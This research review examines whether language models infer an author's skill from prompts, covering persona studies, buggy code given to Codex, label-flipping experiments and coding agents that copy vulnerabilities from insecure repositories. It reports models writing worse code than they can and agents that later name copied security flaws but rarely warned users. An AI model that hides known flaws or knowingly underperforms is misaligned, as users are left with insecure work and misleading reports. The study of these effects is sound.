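Chess skill can be scored objectively, but chess moves reveal little about a player's character. Few people lose on purpose, so a blunder is evidence of weakness or inattention and hardly ever of bad intent. Predicting chess moves therefore doesn't require a model to distinguish malice from incompetence, and the chess results aren't evidence for or against the claim that skill and character are coupled.

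The nearest counterpart in language concerns truthfulness. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that truthful sources resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept, so a model can group them into a truthful persona. If the model infers that persona from a text, it will continue truthfully even on subjects the text hasn't covered.

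They first tested whether the model makes such an inference before it answers. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA and fitted a probe to its activations on the question alone. The probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65 per cent. This is better than guessing but far less accurate than Karvonen's skill probe. The result may also partly reflect the wording of the questions, since some contain a false assumption.

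Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers lowered it to 10 per cent. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at answering questions. A fifth of the data worked about as well as four fifths, as one would expect if training selected an existing persona instead of teaching facts.

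The effect was weaker on a separate set of misconceptions, where true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. Part of the improvement on TruthfulQA may therefore come from patterns in that dataset. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer to its questions.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on invented arithmetic to see where a truthful persona could come from. Each equation began with the name of an agent, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same symbol could mean addition to one agent and subtraction to another. In one version of the data, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. The network then extended an agent's reliability or unreliability to operators it had never seen that agent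 use. In the other version, each agent was right about a different set of operators, and the network showed no such consistent pattern. A model seems to form a general estimate of reliability only if the authors in its training data tend to be consistently reliable or unreliable.

The network also computed answers that it didn't give. A probe recovered the true answer 93 per cent of the time for an unreliable agent, and another probe recovered the false answer 79 per cent of the time for a reliable agent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation were right less than half the time. As in Maia-2, the network had computed the better answer, and the simulated author affected whether the network gave it.

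Joshi and colleagues point out that both answers in their arithmetic were about equally easy to compute. But an expert's answer to a hard problem may take much more computation than a beginner's guess, and a network simulating the beginner might not do that computation at all. The agents in their experiment were also named, whereas a language model has to infer the author from the text. Finally, truthfulness mixes skill with honesty, as the Professor Smith prompt did.

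### Looking for a skill direction in general models

Research on programming gives more direct evidence about skill. *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025) studied language models trained on students' programming records. It reports that probes could recover information about 2,000 students' style and ability from the models' representations of them. Models trained on the process of writing programs held more of this information than models trained only on the resulting programs. But these were specialised models, and the probes don't show that the information controlled how well the models wrote code.

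Recent work on general-purpose models has found several directions that look related to skill, though none is clearly an estimate of the author's competence. Even without steering, activations lay further along Fuentes and Mueller's expertise direction when a user's stated profession matched the question, but this direction represents the user's expertise, not the author's.

*FOCUS* (Wang, Zhang and Chu, 2026) reports gains in accuracy on financial, legal and medical benchmarks. Its method extracts expert persona vectors from language models, separates the vectors for different fields, and controls how strongly each one acts on a given task. The method also includes fine-tuning, so the gains are hard to credit to a representation of expertise alone.

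*SKILL2STEER* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such vectors. Its method turns a written description of a skill into a shift in a model's activations. On one set of questions, accuracy was 46.6 per cent with the right description, 47.9 per cent with a description from a different field, and 37.3 per cent with a random shift of the same size, which was no better than leaving the model alone. The direction of the shift mattered, but the improvement didn't come from the particular skill described. A vector labelled "expert" might likewise improve answers by making a model follow the expected format more closely.

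*The Value Axis* (2026) describes another candidate, a direction that represents whether the model is on the right track. Pushing the activations along it makes the model express more confidence and backtrack less on competition mathematics. Skilled authors are on the right track more often, so this direction could overlap with one for competence, but it concerns how the current attempt is going rather than how able the author is.

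All these results also face the problem, raised in the previous section, that different steering vectors can have the same measured effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also showed that a single score can leave out much of a vector's effect. Adding a random perpendicular vector barely changed how formal a small Qwen model's text was, but it altered the model's next-token scores almost as much as the formality vector had.

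Win rate is also a single score. Karvonen made a second skill vector from the probe's weights, and it raised the larger model's win rate after random openings to 42.2 per cent, compared with 43.2 per cent for the first vector. We can't tell from these win rates which vector is closer to what the network uses, or whether both improve the same parts of its play. Karvonen has stronger evidence that the model represents skill than win rates alone, because the probe also registered low skill after random moves when nobody had altered the activations. But Karvonen didn't test whether blocking this shift to low skill would stop the model from playing badly.

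## Buggy and insecure code in the prompt

Code can be flawed in many unrelated ways, whereas a chess model can show low skill only through bad moves. This makes code a good place to test whether one kind of flaw in the prompt leads to other kinds in the model's output, which the author account predicts but copying does not. But most experiments with flawed code didn't sort the flaws in the output by kind, and some measure something other than the effect of the prompt.

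### The Codex experiment

This research goes back to an appendix of *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. OpenAI's researchers used 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises in which a model writes a function from a description and tests check whether it works. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Some prompts gave Codex only a new problem to solve. Others first showed it three solved problems from those 30, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy.

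The bugs were typical mistakes, and the buggy code often ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer. For example, one function should list the planets between two given planets. The buggy version works only if the first planet is nearer the sun, and otherwise returns an empty list.

Codex performed worse after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Some prompts included a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, but this helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so its default performance was below what it could do.

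The gap may have grown with model size because small models solve few problems even after good examples, so bad examples can't lower their scores much. Larger models also make better use of the prompt, which would widen the gap whether they copy from the examples or infer an author from them.

The researchers sampled at a low temperature, 0.2, which should hide part of any effect of a low skill estimate. If each step in the algebra example had only one possible wrong version, a model imitating the weak author would get about 88 per cent of steps right at this temperature instead of 60. Codex still did clearly worse after buggy examples, so either the flawed continuations were often the most probable ones or small chances of error added up over many tokens.

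In the appendix, the researchers call this behaviour misalignment and give a test for it. A model is misaligned in intent if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can tell when the user wants A and when the user wants B. Codex was able to write better code, since it did so after correct examples. The researchers assumed that it could also tell which code the user wanted, because they thought it would be easy to fine-tune it to detect the instruction to write correct code.

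The test doesn't depend on whether Codex has intentions, or on character in the sense of honesty or malice. A model that accurately continued an honest beginner's code would count as misaligned, because the user wants better code and the model could write it.

One objection is that Codex was unable to write good code after the buggy prompts because they were unfamiliar. The researchers reply in the appendix that GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, contains plenty of poor code, and that they chose common kinds of bugs. This makes unfamiliarity less likely as an explanation but doesn't rule it out, because three well-documented exercises in a row, each subtly wrong, may be rare even though bugs are common. The experiment had no comparison prompt with correct code in an equally unusual form.

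The Codex experiment is in one respect a better test of the author account than several later ones, because the examples solved different problems from the one Codex had to solve, so it could seldom have repeated a bug word for word. Codex may still have picked up a fairly abstract pattern, such as code that does slightly less than described. The researchers reported only how often the new solutions passed the tests, not what was wrong with those that failed. But they released the test prompts, so someone could repeat the experiment and sort the new bugs by kind.

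### Continuing a function that already contains the flaw

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the flaw inside the function that the model had to finish. They made 1,896 unfinished functions by taking correct HumanEval solutions, replacing one operator with its opposite (such as a plus with a minus) and cutting the function off at a later line. They also built a more realistic set from coding contests by pairing rejected programs with later, accepted ones by the same person.

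They tested four models with between 350 million and 6 billion parameters. The table gives the range of their pass rates, in per cent.

| Beginning that the model received | Altered HumanEval solutions | Contest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 41.1 to 54.9 | 24.1 to 37.8 |
| Flawed | 0.5 to 3.1 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| None | 3.9 to 9.3 | 2.9 to 8.6 |

Most of this drop probably comes from the flawed beginnings rather than a loss of skill. The models could only add to the beginning they were given, so completing it as they would the original function usually produced a program that failed. Dinh and colleagues inspected failed solutions from the best model, CodeGen-2B, and found that in 90 per cent of the instances the flaw hadn't changed its usual endings.

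If CodeGen-2B had inferred a careless programmer, it should have changed its ending for the worse, but it mostly continued as if the beginning were correct. The low pass rates therefore don't support the author account. The continuations are only weak evidence against it, though, because one altered operator shows little about a programmer's skill.

Dinh and colleagues also tried to repair the code. In one method, they picked the line whose tokens were least probable compared with the most likely alternatives, had a model rewrite it, and then let the original model continue. This raised CodeGen-2B's pass rate on the HumanEval set from 3.1 to 24.9 per cent. A language model's probabilities therefore contain some information about where the bug is, though ordinary completion makes little use of it. The same method lowered the pass rate for correct beginnings from 54.9 to 49.6 per cent, because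 it sometimes rewrote correct lines.

### Bugs that come from training

A model can also write a bug when its prompt doesn't contain one. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code that came before each buggy line. Since a single line can't run by itself, they compared the next line each model wrote with the original buggy line and with its later fix.

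GPT-4 got 12.27 per cent of these lines right, compared with 29.85 per cent of ordinary lines. On average, a model produced 149 buggy lines and 151 correct ones. Of the buggy lines, 44.44 per cent were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61 per cent.

These prompts ended just before the bug, so the results don't show how buggy code in the prompt affects a model. Some of the lines may be hard to write correctly, since a human programmer had already got them wrong. The exact matches suggest that the models may also have memorised the buggy versions, which were public before anyone fixed them.

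In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of memory more directly. They took a set of one-statement Java bugs paired with their fixes, and searched for each version in a large public code collection that supplied much of the models' training data. They found neither version for 67 per cent of the pairs. When they found only one, it was more often the fix.

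The models nevertheless wrote the buggy line far more often than the corrected one. They wrote it even more often if it had appeared in their training data, while exposure to the fix helped only slightly. Yet when Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the probabilities of the least probable token in each version, and then of the most probable token, both comparisons favoured the corrected line, whatever the model had seen in training. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly probability is spread over the tokens, favoured the bug when only the bug had been in the training data.

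The corrected line can score higher than the buggy line on such a measure even when the model writes the bug. Suppose the first token of the buggy line has a probability of 50 per cent and the first token of the corrected line has a probability of 40 per cent. A later token in the buggy line has a probability of only 30 per cent, though no other token is more likely at that point, and the rest of the corrected line is nearly certain. The corrected line then has the higher minimum token probability, 40 per cent against 30, but a program that always picks the most likely next token will write the bug because the buggy line has the more likely first token.

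This gives limited support to the idea that better performance stays recoverable. The models' probabilities contain a preference for correct code that their output doesn't show, but detecting it requires both versions of the code. The result could also be explained without any estimate of an author, either by memorization or by a context that makes the same mistake likely for both people and models.

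### False examples and the heads that copy them

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, examined models' intermediate computations to learn how they come to repeat errors in their prompts. They had in mind cases like an inexperienced programmer whose bad code leads Codex to write more of it, but their experiments used text classification, in which each answer is a single label. They gave eleven models prompts containing up to 40 examples, drawn from 14 datasets. In the false prompts, they permuted the labels consistently, so that, for instance, every positive film review was labeled "negative".

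They then applied each model's final output step to its earlier layers to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar after true and false examples. Beyond a certain depth, accuracy tended to improve after true examples and fall after false ones. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this divergence began between layers 13 and 14 for nearly every dataset.

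Removing the later layers could therefore make a model more accurate after false examples. The full GPT-J averaged 65.5 per cent after true examples and 37.4 per cent after false ones. Without the layers after the sixteenth, it reached 47.7 per cent after false examples, regaining about 10 of the 28 points lost. The gain was only about 3 points for GPT2-XL and 1 point for GPT-NeoX. Some models thus compute better answers in their early layers than they output, but those answers are still less accurate than the full model's answers after true examples.

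Copying explains a good part of the loss. Halawi and colleagues looked for attention heads that, given a new item, attend to the labels of earlier items of the same class and make those labels more likely. Switching off the five strongest ones in GPT-J reduced the gap between true and false prompts by an average of 38.9 per cent, with only a small loss after true examples. Switching off five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the five heads using a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals, so the heads seem to copy labels in general.

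These heads can copy labels without any estimate of who labelled the examples. But removing them left most of the gap, and one result fits copying less well. With random labels, which follow no consistent wrong rule, GPT-J still lost 15 points after 40 examples, compared with 28 points for consistently permuted labels. It may have copied wrong labels from similar earlier examples, or it may have treated the whole set of examples as unreliable.

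Halawi and colleagues also tested whether the models had merely learned a new meaning for each label, in which case their answers weren't really errors. They replaced the film-review labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". The early layers had done better than chance with the false real-word labels but did not with the letters, so they were drawing on the words' ordinary meanings, which the later layers overrode.

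### Coding agents in insecure repositories

The models in these experiments are old, and they continued whatever text the researchers gave them. A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching files, editing them and running programs. It chooses which existing code to read, so flawed code can enter its context without anyone putting it there.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether insecure code in a repository leads agents to write more insecure code. Each comparison kept the task identical and changed only the security of other code in the repository. The agents ran on recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and the Chinese model GLM 5.3.

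In 96 of the tasks, the agent had to build the server side of a small web application from a specification, with 24 applications each built in four programming frameworks. Depending on the condition, neighbouring folders held secure versions of up to five finished applications, insecure versions, or no applications. The new application didn't depend on its neighbours, and the prompt didn't mention them. An application counted as a success if it passed all the functional tests and resisted all the test attacks.

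The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, compared with having no neighbours. Sun and colleagues report the averages and most of the individual values, and the rest are calculated from those.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
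| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent wrote 288 programs per condition, so a change of 2 to 5 points in a single agent could easily be due to chance. But all three agents did worse when the neighbouring code was insecure and better when it was secure.

The effect was far larger in 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. In these languages, a missing check can let a program read or write outside its own memory. Sun and colleagues removed a piece of code at the site of a known vulnerability and asked the agent to rewrite it from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one version of each task and mostly insecure in the other. The agent's code counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the vulnerability didn't crash it.

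On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91.0 to 42.0 per cent. The smallest drop among the five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which took only the C and C++ tasks, was 25.0 points, so greater ability hasn't removed the effect.

The 35.4-point average probably overstates the effect in everyday work. Sun and colleagues chose tasks for which the project contained similar code, which was true of only 253 of the 804 vulnerabilities they searched. They also had no version without the similar code, because the agent needs the rest of the project to do the task. Some of the 35.4 points must therefore come from secure examples helping the agent.

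The records of two runs show how this happens. GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete a function that builds a file path in a program for smart cards, and in both runs it copied a matching function for another type of card. In the secure version, that function first checked that the path wasn't too long. The agent said it was "applying that block verbatim", and its code, which included the check, passed. In the insecure version, the matching function lacked the check, and so did the agent's copy, which crashed.

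### What instructions change

Sun and colleagues also added different instructions to the prompts, including one to follow the structure and style of the existing code. In the web applications, this instruction increased both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code, and it raised GLM 5.3's loss from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ tasks, it widened the gap between the secure and insecure versions for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points.

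Another instruction warned the agent to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In the web applications, Claude Opus 5 with the warning performed as well as it did without neighbours. The warning helped GLM 5.3 somewhat, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction. The agents also gained less from secure neighbours when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style. In the C and C++ tasks, the warning narrowed the gap for every agent. It seems to make agents rely less on existing code in general, without helping them tell good code from bad.

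A general reminder to follow security best practices made the web applications considerably more secure even without neighbours, and it reduced the harm from insecure neighbours without removing it. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure results to 100 per cent in the secure version and 68.0 per cent in the insecure one. The reminder narrowed the gap between versions more than the warning did for GLM 5.3 and both Claude models, while the warning worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. With either one, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained.

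With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 42.0 to 68.0 per cent in the insecure version even though the flawed code was still there, which suggests that ability stays recoverable. The reminder contained no technical information about the missing check, so the agent must already have known how to write it or been able to work it out. But the reminder was an instruction about the task rather than evidence about an author, so it may have led the agent to check its code more thoroughly without changing any estimate of skill.

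### Flaws that don't apply to the task

Simple copying could explain all these results. The experiment for Sun and colleagues' fourth research question comes closest to distinguishing copying from an inference about the author. They surrounded each web application with programs whose vulnerabilities were of kinds that didn't apply to it. For example, a program that fills in email templates might appear next to one that lets an attacker run system commands, even though the template program never runs system commands.

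An agent that only copied would have no relevant flaws to copy here, but one that wrote like a careless developer should still produce less secure code. Sun and colleagues found only small changes, with no consistent decline across the three agents, even though they told the agents to follow the existing style. That instruction strengthens the influence of neighbouring code when its flaws do apply to the task.

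They then put only one kind of vulnerability in the neighbouring code and measured how often attacks of each kind succeeded against the new code. For attacks of the same kind, success rates rose most for poorly protected passwords, access to files outside the permitted folder, and the injection of scripts into web pages. For attacks of other kinds, the changes were again small and inconsistent.

This result is better explained by the model copying flaws from the prompt than by it inferring that the author is careless in general. It carries some weight because all the flaws concerned security, and carelessness about one protection should be a fairly good sign of carelessness about others.

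However, the agents saw fewer bad examples in this test than in the main experiment. Of the 24 applications, 19 are open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through ordinary input. Because the test excluded neighbours that shared a kind of vulnerability with the target, those 19 could have neighbours only from the other five applications. Other shared vulnerabilities reduced the number further, so none of the 19 had more than four neighbours available and eleven had only one or two, compared with five each in the main experiment. Sun and colleagues found that the influence of neighbours grows as their number rises from one to five, so this test would probably have found a smaller effect whatever the mechanism.

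A small general effect would also be hard to detect. When the prompt gave no instruction about style, insecure neighbours with relevant flaws lowered success by only 3.4 points on average. If the agents mostly copied but also inferred that the developers were a little careless, that inference might lower success by about 1 point, which is well within the noise for 288 programs. The follow-up test has a different weakness, because its neighbours contained code that protected against the kind of attack Sun and colleagues were measuring. An agent could copy that protection even if it had lowered its estimate of the developers.

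The agents may also have had little reason to treat the new code as the work of whoever wrote the neighbouring applications. When Codex continued a file, the buggy functions and the new one appeared to come from the same person. A coding agent has been post-trained as an assistant, and the neighbouring applications are other people's finished work, so it could infer that those people were careless without writing carelessly itself. The result is therefore stronger evidence about how agents use a repository than about how a base model continues a document. A more direct test would put one kind of flaw in the same file as the task and compare a base model with an agent trained from it.

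### Copying conventions that are harmless

If copying explains the results, agents should copy choices that show nothing about skill. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six pairs of equally acceptable programming choices, such as returning an identifier as a number or as text. The study ran 5,625 trials with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In an almost empty repository, all four agents preferred the same option in each pair. The researchers then rewrote the existing code to use the other option throughout and asked the agents to follow its conventions, without saying what those conventions were. The agents switched to the unusual option in 359 of 360 trials. They did so partly because the prompt asked them to, but they had to infer the conventions from the code alone, and nothing in the code suggested that its author was unskilled.

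The location of the examples strongly affected whether the agents adopted the unusual option. When three files dealing with the same part of the program used it and three files for a parallel part didn't, the agents adopted it in 96 per cent of trials. When only the files for the parallel part used it, adoption fell to 4 per cent. Moving a single example to a different file could change adoption from 0 to 100 per cent.

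An estimate of the author should depend much less on location, because if the same people wrote the whole repository, three files in one folder are about as much evidence about them as three files in another. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that agents find and imitate the code most similar to what they have to write. This would also help explain why Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect in the C and C++ tasks, where the surrounding code was very similar to what the agent had to write, than in the web applications, where the neighbouring code belonged to separate programs.

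Written rules changed the agents' behavior more than examples did. Zhu and colleagues made all the existing code conflict with a target option, then varied how they asked for that option. Agents chose it in 59 of 60 trials when a rule gave it precedence over existing code, in 38 when they saw a code example without a rule, and in none when they had no guidance. Sun and colleagues' security reminder was less reliable, perhaps because it stated a general aim and the agent had to notice that the code it was copying conflicted with that aim.

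### Whether agents recognise the flaws they copy

An agent can copy a flaw and still recognize it as one. Sun and colleagues examined this in C and C++ code where an agent had reproduced the target vulnerability. They asked the agent either to review its code for bugs or to explain why it had written the code that way. They put each question to a separate copy of the conversation so that neither answer could influence the other. They also counted how often the agent had warned the user about the vulnerability, unprompted, in its final message. The figures are percentages.

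| Agent's model | Named the flaw when asked about bugs | Said it had followed similarly flawed code | Had warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8 | 78.8 | 0 |

On average, the agents identified the specific bug in 69.9 per cent of cases. Sun and colleagues didn't count vague warnings. Most of the time, then, the agents had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it when they wrote the code. The insecure code was still in the context when they answered, so this result again supports the prediction that ability stays recoverable.

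Reviewing code is easier than writing it, though, because the question directs the agent to look for bugs and the agent has finished code to inspect. In the roughly 30 per cent of cases where the agent didn't name the flaw, it may not have had the knowledge at all.

The agents' explanations are weaker evidence. In 76.5 per cent of cases, the explanation was that the agent had followed other code with a similar vulnerability. A model produces such an explanation after writing the code, and the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the code. An agent that had inferred a careless author might well have mentioned only the code it had read. The explanations are credible because they agree with the main experiment, in which changing the similar code changed what the agents wrote.

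None of these studies tested whether flawed code in the prompt changes a model's character. The missing warnings are the closest evidence, because not mentioning a known flaw would be a failure of honesty. But an agent that names a flaw when asked may not have noticed it while writing the code, and Sun and colleagues didn't compare how candid the agents were in secure and insecure repositories. GLM 5.3 would be the easiest agent to check, because it was the only one whose written reasoning the researchers could read. If that reasoning mentioned the missing check before the agent left it out, oversight would be a less likely explanation for the agent's failure to warn.

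## Expert personas and signs of expertise in the prompt

The sentence "You are an expert in physics" is an author cue that contains no physics for a model to copy. In tests on questions with definite answers, such prompts have usually improved accuracy only slightly or not at all, though many people use them for that purpose.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. They tried each role on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to the person it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer"). In a 2024 revision, they tested nine open models with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. No role significantly improved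 accuracy over the question alone, most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy.

Most of these roles don't imply that the author knows the answer. A lawyer, for example, isn't usually an expert on chemistry. Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than others. Zheng and colleagues also picked the best role for each question in hindsight, and this raised accuracy significantly. That isn't good evidence about skill, because one of 162 slightly different prompts will often produce the right option by luck. When they tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than choosing a role at random.

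Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found clearer signs that a persona's knowledge matters. They tested a different set of 162 personas on seven models, including GPT-4. On MMLU, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education. The psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, 20th on the social sciences and 56th on the whole test. This pattern is consistent with the models simulating a psychologist, who would know less about other subjects.

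Other expert personas fitted this pattern less well. On health questions, the medical personas had an average rank of about 59, while the prompt with no persona ranked first, as it did on MMLU as a whole. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, so some of these gaps may be tiny.

A persona's values affected accuracy too. Personas with liberal or democratic ideologies consistently scored higher than fascist, populist or nationalist ones on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. This gives some support to the prediction that cues about character change a model's skill. But a model may associate these ideologies with different levels of education, in which case the cue was partly about skill.

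Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested expertise more directly, with nine open models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some expert personas matched the field of the whole task. Another model wrote others for each question, at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilization. The personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37 per cent of tasks and getting significantly worse on none when given experts at the middle level. With the most specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 per cent of tasks and improved on half as many.

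Accuracy also rose with the level of skill the prompt described. On average, each further level of education added 0.7 percentage points, and each further level of specialisation added 0.8. There were six levels of education, so going from "uneducated" to "graduate" would add about 3.5 points. The direction is consistent with the control claim, but the effect is small.

Details irrelevant to the task could matter more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the model one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure exaggerates the effect of a typical name or colour, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average compared with no persona. A favourite colour is not evidence of mathematical ability, so something other than an estimate of skill must be affecting these scores, and it may also explain some of the harm from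 expert personas. Expert personas should therefore be compared with irrelevant personas as well as with no persona. Expertise looks somewhat more useful when the comparison is with an irrelevant persona.

### Better form and worse recall

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, asked why earlier results conflict. They tested 12 personas written by Claude Opus 4.6. Eight were experts, one for each category of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks whose answers are scored out of ten by a language model. The other four were general characters, such as a critic. Each persona came in three lengths, from one short sentence to a paragraph of about 150 tokens. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

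| MT-Bench category | No persona | Matching expert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| Roleplay | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| Reasoning | 7.30 | 7.70 |
| Extraction | 6.15 | 6.35 |
| Science and engineering | 7.95 | 8.55 |
| Mathematics | 8.50 | 8.35 |
| Coding | 7.40 | 6.75 |
| Humanities | 8.40 | 7.55 |

The expert personas raised five of the eight scores, but the average fell slightly, from 7.56 to 7.53. Each category has only ten tasks, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The gains also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B improved in four categories, while Mistral-7B got worse in all eight. But all three models did worse in mathematics, coding and the humanities.

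Hu and colleagues report that expert personas of every length tested lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 per cent with the shortest and 66.3 per cent with the longest.

Hu and colleagues explain this difference by suggesting that the two kinds of task depend on different stages of training. A model learns facts in pre-training, and learns format, tone and when to refuse in post-training. They suggest that a persona puts the model into an "instruction-following mode" that makes it worse at recalling facts. The science persona, for example, added no knowledge but led to better-structured answers, which the judge preferred. A "safety monitor" persona likewise made models refuse harmful requests more often. Longer personas tended to help form more and hurt recall more, as this explanation predicts. But Hu and colleagues didn't look inside the models to see whether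 such a mode exists.

A lower estimate of the author's skill probably didn't cause the losses, since the personas describe the author as capable. Some of the losses also look more like disruption than ignorance. Given the persona of a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant" rather than a social scientist, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent on social science questions, although guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. Hu and colleagues took the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, so a prompt that made one letter more likely in general would lower the score without affecting the model's knowledge.

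The wording of some personas may also have lowered accuracy. The reasoning expert keeps its reasoning "tight", and one version of the mathematician shows only essential steps, but models often solve problems better when they write out more of their working. In one example, Mistral-7B had to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With the mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

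Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained on the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Every persona, whatever its field, improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert did no better than a random persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from the longer prompt, which strengthened the models' reasoning, rather than from the expertise it described.

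PRISM is a system that uses persona-style answers only for requests where they seem to help. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average MT-Bench score to 7.76. It left MMLU accuracy unchanged by turning the persona style off for about 94 per cent of the questions, which avoided the harm of expert personas but did not make the model more knowledgeable.

### Why a skilled assistant has little to gain

Even if a model's estimate of skill fully controlled its performance, an expert persona might not help an assistant much. Suppose skilled authors get 90 per cent of questions right and unskilled authors get 50 per cent. A base model that gives equal weight to both will be right 70 per cent of the time. If post-training raises the weight on skilled authors to 95 per cent, the assistant will be right 88 per cent of the time. A prompt that raises that weight to 100 per cent would add 20 points to the base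 model's score but only 2 to the assistant's. A prompt that reduces it to zero would lower the assistant's score by 38 points.

Older results from models without this post-training are consistent with the example. The Professor Smith prompt made answers more truthful, correct examples improved Codex's code, and Karvonen's skill vector helped most after random openings, when the chess model's estimate of skill was low. The persona studies by Zheng, Luz de Araujo, Hu and their colleagues all tested post-trained models, but they also differ from these experiments in many other ways. A cleaner test would give the same expert cue to a base model and to the assistant trained from it.

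A claim of expertise may be weak evidence of skill. Under Bayes' rule, it raises the estimate of skill only if such claims are more common in texts by skilled authors than in other texts. Textbooks and published proofs rarely open with a claim that their author is an expert, while advertisements and boastful forum posts often do. Three correct solutions in the prompt would be better evidence, because an unskilled author can claim expertise more easily than produce them.

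As in the algebra example, some tests would miss a small change in the estimate, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero and Hu and colleagues used only the most probable letter.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues argue that a model should ideally be competent without being told to act as an expert. If developers have achieved this, expert personas will make little difference whether or not the model estimates the author's skill. The weak results for expert personas are therefore poor evidence against the control claim, and cues that suggest low skill would test it better.

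### Naming a source

A base model has more room to improve, and a web address can indicate something about the author without giving the model any text to copy. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on web documents, each preceded by its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. They left out the addresses for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. They then put different addresses in front of test questions, with no worked examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests of common sense and school science.

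| Address in front of the question | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 69.6 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6 | 66.7 | 41.1 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9 | 70.7 | 45.7 | 52.4 |

The trivia site raised all four scores, and the forum lowered them. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but the 7.3-point gap between the two sites on CommonsenseQA is probably real. The model must have used something it had learned about the texts from each site.

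The model may have learned the type of text rather than the authors' skill. A trivia site, unlike a forum, is full of short factual questions with answers, much like the tests. Comparing two trivia sites, one careful and one full of errors, would separate these explanations.

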